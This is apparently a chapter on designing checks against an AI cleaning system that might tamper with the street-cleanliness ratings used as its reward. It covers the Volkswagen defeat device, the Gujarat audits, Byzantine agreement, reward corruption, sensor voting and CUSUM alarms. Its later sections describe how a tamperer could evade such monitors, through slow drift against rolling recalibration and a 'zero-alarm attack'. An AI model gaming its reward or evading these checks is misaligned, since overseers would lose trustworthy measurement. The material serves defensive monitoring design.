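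Random visits are slow to detect small-scale tampering. If only one street has an inflated rating, supervisors have a 10% chance of visiting it in one day and a 41% chance within five days, and they need 22 days to reach 90%. Random visits are also slow to measure how far the tampering extends, because if ten streets have inflated ratings, supervisors will visit an average of one of them a day.

The city can improve on this by sending some visits to streets where the cameras disagree with the evaluator. It shouldn't send all of them there, because a mat that fools both devices produces no disagreement, so its street would never be visited. If five of the 20 visits follow the cameras and 15 remain random, the random visits still have a 55% chance of reaching at least one of ten inflated streets in a day, and a 98% chance over five days.

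### Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Diesel emissions testing shows what can happen when everyone knows a check's conditions in advance. To certify a car for sale in the United States, a laboratory runs it on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a fixed sequence of speeds, starting with a cold engine. After a ten-minute pause, it repeats the first part of the sequence with the engine warm.

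Volkswagen installed software that detected this test and ran the full emissions controls only while it lasted, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency's September 2015 notice of violation listed some of the signals the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. On rollers, a car speeds up and slows down with almost no steering, which rarely happens on a road. Volkswagen told regulators that the cars had a second calibration, or set of engine settings, for certification tests only, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

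In a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the Volkswagen engineer James Liang admitted that he and his colleagues had realised their new engine could not both satisfy customers and meet the stricter American emissions limits. They then planned software to cheat the test. An AI that can't keep every street clean at the cost the city will accept has a similar motive.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by measuring emissions under different conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned them to test diesel cars in ordinary driving. They fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on Californian motorways, city streets and hill roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars also went through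 the certification test at a state laboratory. The report calls the cars A, B and C. Cars A and B had the high readings, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies them as Volkswagens.

The table gives their average emissions of nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

| Car | Laboratory test | Motorway | Los Angeles streets | Hill road |
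|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 0.614 | 0.989 | 1.505 |
| B | 0.016 | 0.344 | 0.809 | 0.671 |
| C | Not tested | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.409 |

Both Volkswagens passed comfortably in the laboratory. On the road, car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and car B 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. On the hill road, car A emitted about 68 times as much per kilometre as in the laboratory.

A gap like this could also come from a bad instrument, so the researchers ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's own during car B's certification test on the rollers. The portable equipment measured 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory's measured 0.018. If anything, the portable equipment read low, and an error of that size cannot explain a factor of five, let alone 35. The city should likewise use its supervisors' instrument beside the handheld evaluator, on the same streets at the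 same time, before relying on it elsewhere. Otherwise, it won't know whether a later gap comes from the instrument or from the conditions.

Thompson and colleagues also considered innocent explanations. None of the cars signalled a malfunction. Cold engines pollute more, but the road tests began with warm engines, which should have made road emissions lower. Car A's emissions rose when its filter burned off collected soot, but at most they roughly doubled. The researchers suggested technical reasons for the difference between cars B and C, such as an undersized catalyst or a different way of dosing the fluid that cleans the exhaust. They didn't accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

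That caution was reasonable, because a high reading on the road doesn't prove tampering. Car C, for example, emitted around or below the limit on most routes but about ten times the limit on the hill road. The readings showed that the laboratory result did not describe ordinary driving, but the reason became clear only in September 2015, when regulators demanded an explanation and Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

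Testing outside the laboratory wasn't enough, either. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B's emissions averaged six times the limit. But on flat stretches, with cruise control holding the car at 120 kilometres an hour, they fell below the limit. Somebody who tested it only there would have found nothing wrong. Choosing streets at random has the same weakness if the supervisors always arrive at ten in the morning in dry weather, so the city should also send them at different hours and in different weather.

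The check was cheap for what it uncovered. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report an award of about $69,000 for the project, while the penalty in Volkswagen's criminal case was $2.8 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. Within days of the notice of violation, EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for such software and stop relying only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

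### Gujarat's auditors had a reason to report low readings

The laboratory's readings of the Volkswagens were accurate because the cars really were clean while they were on the rollers, so paying its technicians differently would have changed nothing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the people taking the measurements caused the problem.

Factories there that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly emissions audit to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

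The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants, lasting two years. They chose about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
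- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. These *back-checks* measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

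Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants at 75–100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

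The new system reduced such false reports by about 80% and the average gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks by roughly 70%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year also reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so a switch to more honest firms can't explain the whole change. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, auditors placed 39% of the soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

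The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

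Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times. Accurate measurement changed behaviour mainly where a bad reading was likely to bring a severe penalty. For the city, too, spot checks will discourage tampering only if the consequences of failing one outweigh the gains from tampering.

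The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but two comparisons give some indication. Auditors' reported pollution levels rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. And auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants of that kind, apparently because they realised that somebody might check those too. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers didn't assign the timing of the pay or these recent back-checks at random. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

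Even in the new system, plant operators knew when the auditor was coming. They could run their pollution controls that day, as Volkswagen's cars did in lab tests, and an honest auditor would record a low reading. Unannounced back-checks can detect this as well as lying by auditors, but a gap between the two readings doesn't show which one happened.

The city's equivalent risk is that the company running the cleaning AI also hires the inspector. The city can avoid this by paying inspectors itself, assigning them to streets at random and sending supervisors to repeat some of their ratings. The supervisors can't wait ten days, as the colleges did, because the litter will have changed by evening. Paying inspectors for accuracy works only if the supervisors are honest, because the bonus rewards agreement with the supervisor. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with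 auditors over time.

An AI rater's training reward acts like the auditor's fee. If a developer trains the rater on the approval of the companies it rates, the rater may learn to be lenient. It is better to reward the rater for matching back-checks, and to make sure it can't tell which cases will be back-checked.

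## How many sources are needed, and how to combine them

If two sources disagree, the city knows that at least one is wrong but not which, so it needs a third to outvote the bad one. This works reliably only if no more than one source is wrong, because two sources that are wrong in the same way will outvote the good one.

### Counting the sources

Let q now be the largest number of sources that can be wrong at once, through faults or tampering. Assume for the moment that the other sources have no noise, so they give the exact true value.

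If at most q sources can be wrong and q + 1 agree, the value they share is true, because at least one of them is right and the rest agree with it. A city with q + 1 sources will therefore always notice when a source is wrong, because the sources will conflict.

Recovering the true value after a conflict takes more sources: at least 2q + 1 if up to q can be wrong. At least q + 1 of them are then honest and agree with each other, so the majority gives the true value. With only 2q sources, the city might see q readings of 50 and q of 90, and the readings would look the same whichever group was honest.

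The city cannot learn q from the readings, so it has to work it out from the list of what its sources share. If one password opens the records of two sources, a tamperer who has it can make both wrong, so q is at least 2 and the city needs at least five sources. With only three, the two altered records would be the majority.

### When no trusted computer counts the votes

The majority rule assumes that one trusted computer collects all the readings. Suppose instead that the city's cleaning office, pay office and auditor each have their own computer, and all three must act on the same rating. A corrupt computer can now send 90 to one office and 50 to another.

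*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for generals who communicate by messenger. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell each other what they heard. One of the three may be a traitor. If lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and lieutenant 2 says he heard "retreat", either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to obey in case the commander is loyal. Lieutenant 2 has to obey an order to retreat for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

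A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he heard, then follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two correct versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants end up with the same three versions and make the same decision.

Coping with q traitors takes at least 3q + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues prove this by supposing that 3q generals were enough. Three generals could then each simulate q of them and solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. Approximate agreement takes just as many generals, even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. The number of messages also grows quickly, from 9 per order among four generals with one possible traitor to 156 among seven with two.

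These limits apply when a traitor can misreport what he heard. If nobody can forge signatures, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can't invent an order and a commander who signs two different orders can be caught. The city can get the same benefit by having each device sign its readings. But signatures only establish what a device sent. An evaluator pointed at a mat will sign a rating that is too high, so the city still needs more than 2q sources to recover the true rating.

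| Sources or computers that may be wrong | To detect that something is wrong | To recover the true value, with a trusted counter | To agree without a trusted counter or signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | q + 1 | 2q + 1 | 3q + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

### Observing a reward from several places

The same counting applies to an AI that learns from rewards. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no strategy is safe against unlimited corruption. They also studied what an AI can do when only a limited number of states have corrupt rewards.

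Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states and many good ones, in which an agent that maximises the observed reward still fails, as does one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. In the worst case, both average 1 − 1/n less reward per step than the best possible behaviour, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt and 1 is the highest reward. With n = 100, the loss is 0.99. Both agents learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so they never get evidence against a corrupt state that shows a high reward.

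Everitt and colleagues' remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the AI observe the reward of one state from another. For example, suppose two streets each have a camera, and a clean street is worth 1 and a dirty one 0. The AI can assume that at most one camera is wrong. The table shows what it can conclude when each camera covers only its own street and when each covers both.

| What each camera sees | Camera 1 shows | Camera 2 shows | True values still possible (street 1, street 2) |
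|---|---|---|---|
| Its own street | Street 1: 0 | Street 2: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both streets | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the first case, the AI can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both cameras to be wrong. In the second case, it can rule out every answer except (0, 1) for the same reason. A majority vote would need three cameras, but two are enough here because they agree, and q + 1 agreeing sources must be right. If they had disagreed about a street, the AI couldn't have settled the question.

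Their Theorem 19 gives general conditions under which some strategy will learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. The AI must be able to travel between any two states, and to observe each state's reward from either at least one place known to be safe or more than 2q places. The proof uses the same counting as before. It doesn't establish that learning is fast, because its strategy wanders at random. For ten states, four actions and journeys of up to five steps on average, the proof's upper limit is about 21 billion steps.

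One safe source can replace any number of doubtful ones, but the city has to know beforehand that it is safe. If the city knows that nobody can mislead or influence a supervisor, that supervisor's count settles a street's rating even if every camera is wrong.

The theorem also assumes that errors arise where the observer is, not in the thing observed. A mat breaks this assumption because it makes every camera wrong about the same street. Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption natural for faulty senses but suggest different ones for other problems, such as mistakes by a human evaluator.

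Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare ways of training an AI. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if no reward is corrupt, because the AI can observe each state's reward only from that state. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI infers a person's goals by watching them act, is a borderline case, because the AI learns mainly about states it could soon reach. Careful human evaluations can meet the condition if the AI receives them somewhere safe, such as the laboratory. Stories that convey human values can also meet it, because the AI can hear about the same state in many places. They conclude that combining several kinds of evidence may often be safest.

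If the AI can't cross-check its rewards, it can limit the damage by *quantilising*, which means choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid in which the goal tiles were worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile showed 1 but was worth 0. A standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01. An agent that picked among tiles showing at least 0.8 earned 0.77 on average, although its results varied widely between runs. The method depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones.

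### Sensors that measure different things

In factories and vehicles, the sensors often measure different quantities, so engineers can't compare their readings directly. A model of how the system changes over time can relate the readings to each other. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, ask how many sensors an attacker can control before engineers can no longer work out the system's true state. They let the attacker report any values, but assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout and that the other sensors have no noise.

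Their answer is that any two different starting states must produce different readings, at some point, on more than 2q sensors. Suppose only 2q sensors gave different readings for two states. An attacker who controlled q of them could make those q report what they would show in the other state. The readings would then fit either state, with q corrupt sensors in each case.

A cleaning robot moving along a street at constant speed might have two position sensors and a speedometer. If one position sensor places it 10 metres ahead of the other, the speedometer can't show which is right, because it would read the same in both positions. Only two sensors can distinguish the two positions, and correcting one attack requires three. A third position sensor would show which reading is wrong, and the robot could still work out its speed by comparing positions over time.

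Fawzi and colleagues show that the number of correctable attacks is always less than half the number of sensors. In almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, it is the largest whole number below half, which is one for three or four sensors and two for five or six. But the exceptions include ordinary designs, such as the robot with the speedometer, so engineers need to check the condition for their own system.

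Finding the corrupt sensors can be hard even when the condition holds. The most powerful method looks for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that would explain the data, but no known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the corrections to the readings, though it can correct fewer attacks in some systems. But when all the sensors measure the same quantity directly, the faster method gives the middle reading, which tolerates errors in fewer than half of the sensors.

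### Choosing an alarm rule

Suppose each source now reports only whether a street is dirty. Each source misses 5% of dirty streets and wrongly reports 2% of clean ones as dirty, independently of the others. The city can choose how many sources must report a street as dirty before it raises an alarm. Requiring more sources reduces false alarms but increases misses.

| Alarm rule | Misses | False alarms | Sources a tamperer must silence |
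|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 5% | 2% | 1 |
| Any one of two | 0.25% | 3.96% | 2 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.04% | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.12% | 2 |

If any one of two is enough, the city misses a dirty street only when both sources do, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05. A clean street causes no false alarm only when both sources stay silent, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.98². If both must report the street, these calculations swap over. With two of three, a miss requires at least two sources to miss at once:

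3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073.

Suppose 10 of the 200 streets are dirty, and the two supervisors visit every street with an alarm. If either of two sources can raise an alarm, they get about 10 real alarms and 7.5 false ones a day, which uses up most of their 20 visits and leaves too few for random checks. Requiring both sources nearly eliminates false alarms but misses about one dirty street a day. Requiring two of three sources gives about ten alarms a day, misses a dirty street about once every two weeks, and raises a false alarm about every four or five days.

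The last column of the table matters more when the AI might tamper. Requiring both sources to agree that a street is dirty makes tampering easier than using one source, because the AI can choose whichever is easier to silence. In general, if k of n sources must report a dirty street, a tamperer has to silence n − k + 1 of them. Someone who wants to cause a false alarm, perhaps to make the city lose faith in the check, has to corrupt k sources.

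All the percentages above assume that the sources err independently. If a tenth of each source's misses come from a common cause that affects all the sources, the combined miss rate rises from 0.25% to about 0.7% when either of two sources is enough to flag tampering, and from 0.73% to about 1.1% when two of three are required.

### Combining several ratings into one

An alarm rule needs only a yes or no from each source, but the city may also want one accepted rating to use as the AI's reward. If the three sources give a street 50, 54 and 90, the average is about 65 and the *median*, or middle reading, is 54. Raising the 90 to 100 lifts the average to 68 but leaves the median at 54. Lamport and colleagues list the median as one way to take a majority when the values can be ordered.

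The median also works when honest sources have noise. Of 2q + 1 readings, q lie on each side of the middle one. If the middle reading is wrong, at most q − 1 others are, so each side contains at least one honest reading. The accepted rating therefore always lies between the lowest and highest honest readings.

Using the median slightly reduces precision. If three untampered sources have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 2.0 points and that of their median 2.3. Tampering can also still raise the rating slightly. If the AI always makes one source give the highest reading, the median becomes the higher of the two untampered readings, which is about 2 points too high on average. If one of those two sources is the litter scales, with an error of 15 points, the median is about 6 points too high on average.

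The city could give more weight to its more precise sources. When the errors are independent, the most precise average weights each source by 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its errors. With errors of 3.5 points for the evaluator and the cameras and 15 for the scales, the weights are about 49%, 49% and 3%. But if somebody adds 40 points to the evaluator's rating, the weighted average rises by 19 points, compared with 13 for an unweighted average.

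The city learns these weights during the trusted period, when nobody is tampering, but a source that is very precise then can be easy to tamper with later.

Weighted votes have a similar weakness. The most accurate vote of independent sources gives each source a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the source is right. This assumes that p is the same for clean and dirty streets, and that both are equally common. A source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39. The better source can outvote two of the others, so a tamperer who controls it decides any vote among the three. To prevent this, the city can cap the weights so that the sources any one tamperer could reach have less than half the total.

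### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

The A320 had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. The software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes relied on one such sensor at a time. If the angle of attack gets too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The A320's flight computers normally prevent this.

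Albright (2016), who reproduces the investigators' timeline and findings, traces the failure to three days earlier, when somebody rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors and water got into sensors 1 and 2. The water froze while the aircraft cruised at about 32,000 feet. Between 15:04 and 15:06, the two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal values for that part of the flight. The monitoring system gave no warning because they stuck at almost the same time and at almost the same angle. The stall warning later sounded at about the right angle, which indicates that sensor 3 was still working.

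The crew then set out to demonstrate the computers' protection against flying too slowly. Airbus's manual specified 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet while approaching the airport. The captain let the speed fall and waited for the protection to act, but it didn't because two sensors were stuck at a cruising angle. The stall warning sounded at 15:45:05, at 99 knots, and the captain applied full power. But the stabiliser on the tail had already moved to its full nose-up position, and the extra thrust raised the nose further. The crew lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

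A less similar source had detected the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The difference triggered a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. The second calculation didn't depend on the frozen sensors, so it could reveal their error even though their readings matched.

An Airbus A321 flying near Pamplona, Spain, in 2014 provides a clearer case of a working sensor being outvoted. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze, and a flight computer rejected the data from the working one because it differed from theirs, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. This time the protection acted when it shouldn't have and pushed the nose down. To fly level, the pilot had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back. The security firm Pen Test Partners points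 out that the crew would have had less room to recover at a lower altitude. EASA's *AD 2015-0135R3*, the European aviation regulator's directive on replacing such sensors across the A320 family, cites an A321 on which two of them became blocked.

A majority vote among three sensors can override one wrong reading, but at Perpignan a single wash had disabled two sensors. With q = 2, a majority vote would have needed five sensors to recover the true angle.

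### Testing a backup before it is needed

A backup can fail without anyone noticing if nothing normally depends on it. Suppose the city keeps a spare litter scale in a depot, and such scales have a 10% chance of breaking each year. After five years without a test, the chance that the spare is broken is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the city tests it every year and repairs any failure at once, a broken scale stays broken for half a year on average, so the chance that it is broken when the city needs it falls to about 5%. With monthly tests, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

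Sources that vote every day also need testing. If one of three fails and the other two keep outvoting it, the accepted rating stays correct, but the city has only two working sources left. If a second source then fails, there could be no majority, or the two failed sources could give the same wrong rating and outvote the good one.

A test has to change what the sensor measures, because a stuck sensor can still give a plausible reading. The frozen sensors on the A320 showed plausible angles for cruising flight, so looking at them during the cruise would not have revealed the fault. Similarly, a camera that keeps sending yesterday's picture of a clean street looks fine until the street gets dirty. The city can put a known amount of litter on a clean street and see whether the camera score falls and the alarm reaches a supervisor. Unlike checking that the camera is switched on, this tests everything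 from the lens to the alarm.

The city also has to be ready for the backup to fail the test. BEA's *Hands across the sea* (2011) describes the Perpignan crew as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A crew checking it would have stayed high enough to recover and ended the test at a speed chosen beforehand. The check programme gave minimum speeds, but the crew never called them out, and the aircraft slowed below its 107-knot minimum seven seconds before the stall warning. Likewise, when the city tests whether the cameras can replace the evaluator, it should keep the evaluator running and not give any reward based on the cameras alone.

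Testing and maintenance can also make several sources fail together, as the wash at Perpignan did. If one technician adjusts the evaluator and the cameras on the same morning with the same badly printed colour chart, both may be wrong by the same amount. If different people service them on different days, and the city compares the scores after each visit, it may notice the first mistake before anyone repeats it.

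## Detecting a disagreement that is more than noise

Comparing the evaluator with the cameras gives the city 200 residuals a day. To find those that are more than noise, the city makes the two sets of readings comparable, learns how much honest readings normally differ, sets an alarm threshold and accumulates evidence over several days. It then tests the procedure on tampering it has staged.

### Making the two readings comparable

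Both readings have to describe the same street at about the same time. If the inspector rates a street at 9 a.m. and the city uses a camera image from noon, the residual includes the effect of three hours of new litter. The city therefore uses the image taken closest in time to the inspector's visit and rejects it if the gap is more than ten minutes. It also keeps a list of which streets each camera shows, because a camera near a junction may show two.

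The scores must use the same scale, too. The camera software reports d, the percentage of the surface that looks different from the image of the clean street. The city collects pairs of honest readings and finds that a straight line describes them well:

e = 98 − 6d.

If a camera reports 4%, the city expects a handheld rating of 74. If it reports 8%, the city expects 50.

Cameras sometimes fail, and the city should leave out any day without a camera score. Suppose the database instead stores a 0 whenever an image doesn't arrive. On this scale, 0 means a spotless street, so the city expects a rating of 98. If somebody has changed a dirty street's rating from 50 to 90, the residual is −8 instead of +40, which hides the tampering. Repeating yesterday's score isn't safe either, because anyone who can disconnect the camera can choose which score the system repeats. The city should also count the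 missing days on each street. If images go missing mostly when the handheld rating is high, a supervisor should visit.

### Learning how honest readings differ

The line and the normal size of the residuals both come from the trusted period, which might be a month when a supervisor accompanies every inspector and the ratings don't affect the AI's reward.

Any tampering in that month would become part of the city's baseline. If every rating were 10 points too high, the fitted line would start at 108 instead of 98 and the residuals would still average zero. Tampering on only a few streets also makes the alarm less sensitive. If 20 of the 200 streets have ratings inflated by 10 points, the average residual rises by 1 point and the standard deviation rises from 5 to 5.8. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average then sounds at +18.5 instead of +15, and its chance of catching a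 10-point inflation falls from 16% to less than 5%.

The single standard deviation of 5 can also hide differences between streets. Suppose it is 8 on a street with trees, where leaves and shadows make the scores noisier, and 4 on a bare street. With an alarm at +15, the street with trees produces a false alarm about once a month and the bare street about once in 31 years. To avoid this, the city can divide each residual by that street's own standard deviation to get z. An alarm at z = 3 then gives every street the same false-alarm rate. The examples below use a standard deviation of 5 points for every street.

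A month of data gives only an estimate of the standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulates 10,000 such estimates, each from 25 small groups of readings. Half are below the true value, and a tenth are less than 90% of it. Alarm limits based on a low estimate are too narrow. If the true standard deviation is 5.5 points and the city believes it is 5, an alarm set at +15 produces more than twice as many false alarms as planned.

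The chapter recommends widening the limits to allow for this. In an example with 100 trusted readings, the limits had to be about 15% wider to give a 90% chance of keeping false alarms at or below the intended rate. The chapter cites work by Gandy and Kvaloy showing that such a change delays the detection of real shifts only slightly.

Sensor readings also drift without tampering. Dust on a camera lens makes a street look dirtier, which lowers the expected rating and raises the residual. If the effect grows by 0.1 points a day, the residual is about 5 points too high after 50 days, even though nobody has altered the ratings.

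If the city recalculates the normal residual from the latest 30 days, a patient tamperer can exploit this. Suppose the tamperer inflates the rating by another 0.1 points each day. The 30-day average rises too, lagging by about 15 days, so the residual never looks more than about 1.5 points too high, even though the rating is 20 points too high after 200 days. The city should therefore recalibrate only against a source it trusts, such as supervisors' counts, and keep the old settings so that it can see how far they have moved in a year.

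### Single readings and averages

Suppose the AI inflates a street's rating by 10 points, or two standard deviations. An alarm set at +15 points has a 0.135% chance of going off on any one honest reading, which means about one false alarm every four days over 200 streets. But it goes off on an inflated reading only if ordinary noise adds at least 5 more points, which happens 16% of the time. Lowering the threshold to +10 catches half of the inflated readings but causes four or five false alarms a day.

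Averaging works much better because the average of nine independent residuals has a standard deviation of only 5/√9, or 1.7 points. The city can therefore lower the threshold to +5, which is still three standard deviations above zero. Nine inflated readings average about 10, three standard deviations above the new threshold, so the alarm catches the inflation 99.9% of the time. If the city averages separate blocks of nine days, it gets about one false alarm every 33 days across all the streets.

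These figures assume the errors are independent from one day to the next, but in a wet week the scoring model may overrate the same street every day. If the errors on any two days have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 2.7 points instead of 1.7. About six of the 200 streets then produce a false alarm in each block of nine days, and the alarm misses 3% of the inflated streets instead of 0.1%.

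An average is also slow to reflect recent tampering. If the inflation began five days ago, the nine-day average includes four readings from before it, so the average is only about 5.6 points too high and the alarm has a 63% chance of sounding. The city would do better with a method that doesn't require knowing in advance when the tampering began.

### Adding up the evidence

Control engineers distinguish *stateless* tests, which look at each residual alone, from *stateful* tests, which keep track of earlier ones, as *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains. The usual stateful test is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician Page proposed for detecting a change in an average. The one-sided version, in the form that SAS's *XCHART Statement* gives in the manual for its statistical software, is

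S = max(0, previous S + z − k).

Here z is the residual in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that the city subtracts from every reading. S starts at 0 and can't go below it. Honest readings average zero, so subtracting k usually pulls S back down. If the readings are consistently too high, S climbs until it passes the alarm level, h.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting k to half the shift one wants to detect quickly. The city wants to catch inflation of two standard deviations, so it sets k to 1, and it sets h to 5. The table shows one street's results over five days.

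| Day | Residual in points | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

The alarm sounds on the fifth day, although no single residual reached +15. S has been above zero for five readings, so the change probably began about five days ago. Dividing S by five and adding k gives a rough estimate of the average shift, 2.06 standard deviations or 10.3 points.

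If a camera image is missing, S stays the same. After an alarm, S normally goes back to 0. When the city has just repaired something and isn't sure the repair worked, it can restart S at half the alarm level instead. In the textbook chapter's example, which uses k = 0.5 and watches for shifts in both directions, this shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 readings to about 6. The average time between false alarms drops only from 465 readings to 430.

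The allowance has to exceed what honest readings add to S on average, or S will climb to the alarm level even when nothing is wrong. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, combine the squared residuals from a machine's many sensors into one number. With m sensors, that number averages m in honest operation, and they prove that S stays bounded if the allowance is larger than m. The city's z averages zero, so any positive allowance k is enough. Keeping the sign also suits the city, because squaring would make a rating 10 points too low look as suspicious as one 10 points too high.

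The next table compares an alarm on single readings with two cumulative sums. It shows how many daily readings of one street it takes, on average, to set off an alarm. The cumulative-sum figures come from tables by SAS, except the one marked with an asterisk, which extends those tables by calculation.

| Constant inflation | Single reading above +15 | Cumulative sum, k = 1, h = 2.5 | Cumulative sum, k = 1, h = 5 |
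|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 741 | 716 | about 107,000* |
| 2.5 points | 161 | 68 | 931 |
| 5 points | 44 | 13 | 38 |
| 7.5 points | 15 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 10 points | 6.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 15 points | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

With an alarm level of 2.5, the cumulative sum gives about as many false alarms as the single-reading test and finds a 10-point inflation in half the time. With a level of 5, it finds that inflation about as fast as the single-reading test, but across 200 streets it gives a false alarm about every 18 months instead of every four days. This lower false alarm rate depends on accurate calibration. If the true standard deviation is 5.5 points instead of 5, a false alarm comes about every three months.

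Single readings are still useful for detecting large changes. When a rating suddenly jumps by 15 points, the single-reading alarm goes off after two days on average, a day sooner than the cumulative sum with a level of 5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often run both tests for this reason.

### How much tampering the alarm tolerates

A tamperer who adds a constant 2.5 points to a street's rating goes 931 days on average without an alarm. If the tamperer adds a constant 5 points, the readings exceed the allowance about half the time, and noise alone raises S to the alarm level after 38 days on average.

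But a tamperer who can read the camera score before the inspector files the rating can avoid that risk by choosing a rating each day that is exactly 5 points above the one the city expects. Then z is 1, z − k is 0 and S never rises, so the tamperer can inflate the ratings by an average of 5 points indefinitely. Murguia and Ruths call this a *zero-alarm attack*. They assume that the attacker knows the readings, the model and the detection rule, and can alter every sensor, which they describe as the worst case. An AI with access to the city's databases might come close to that worst case.

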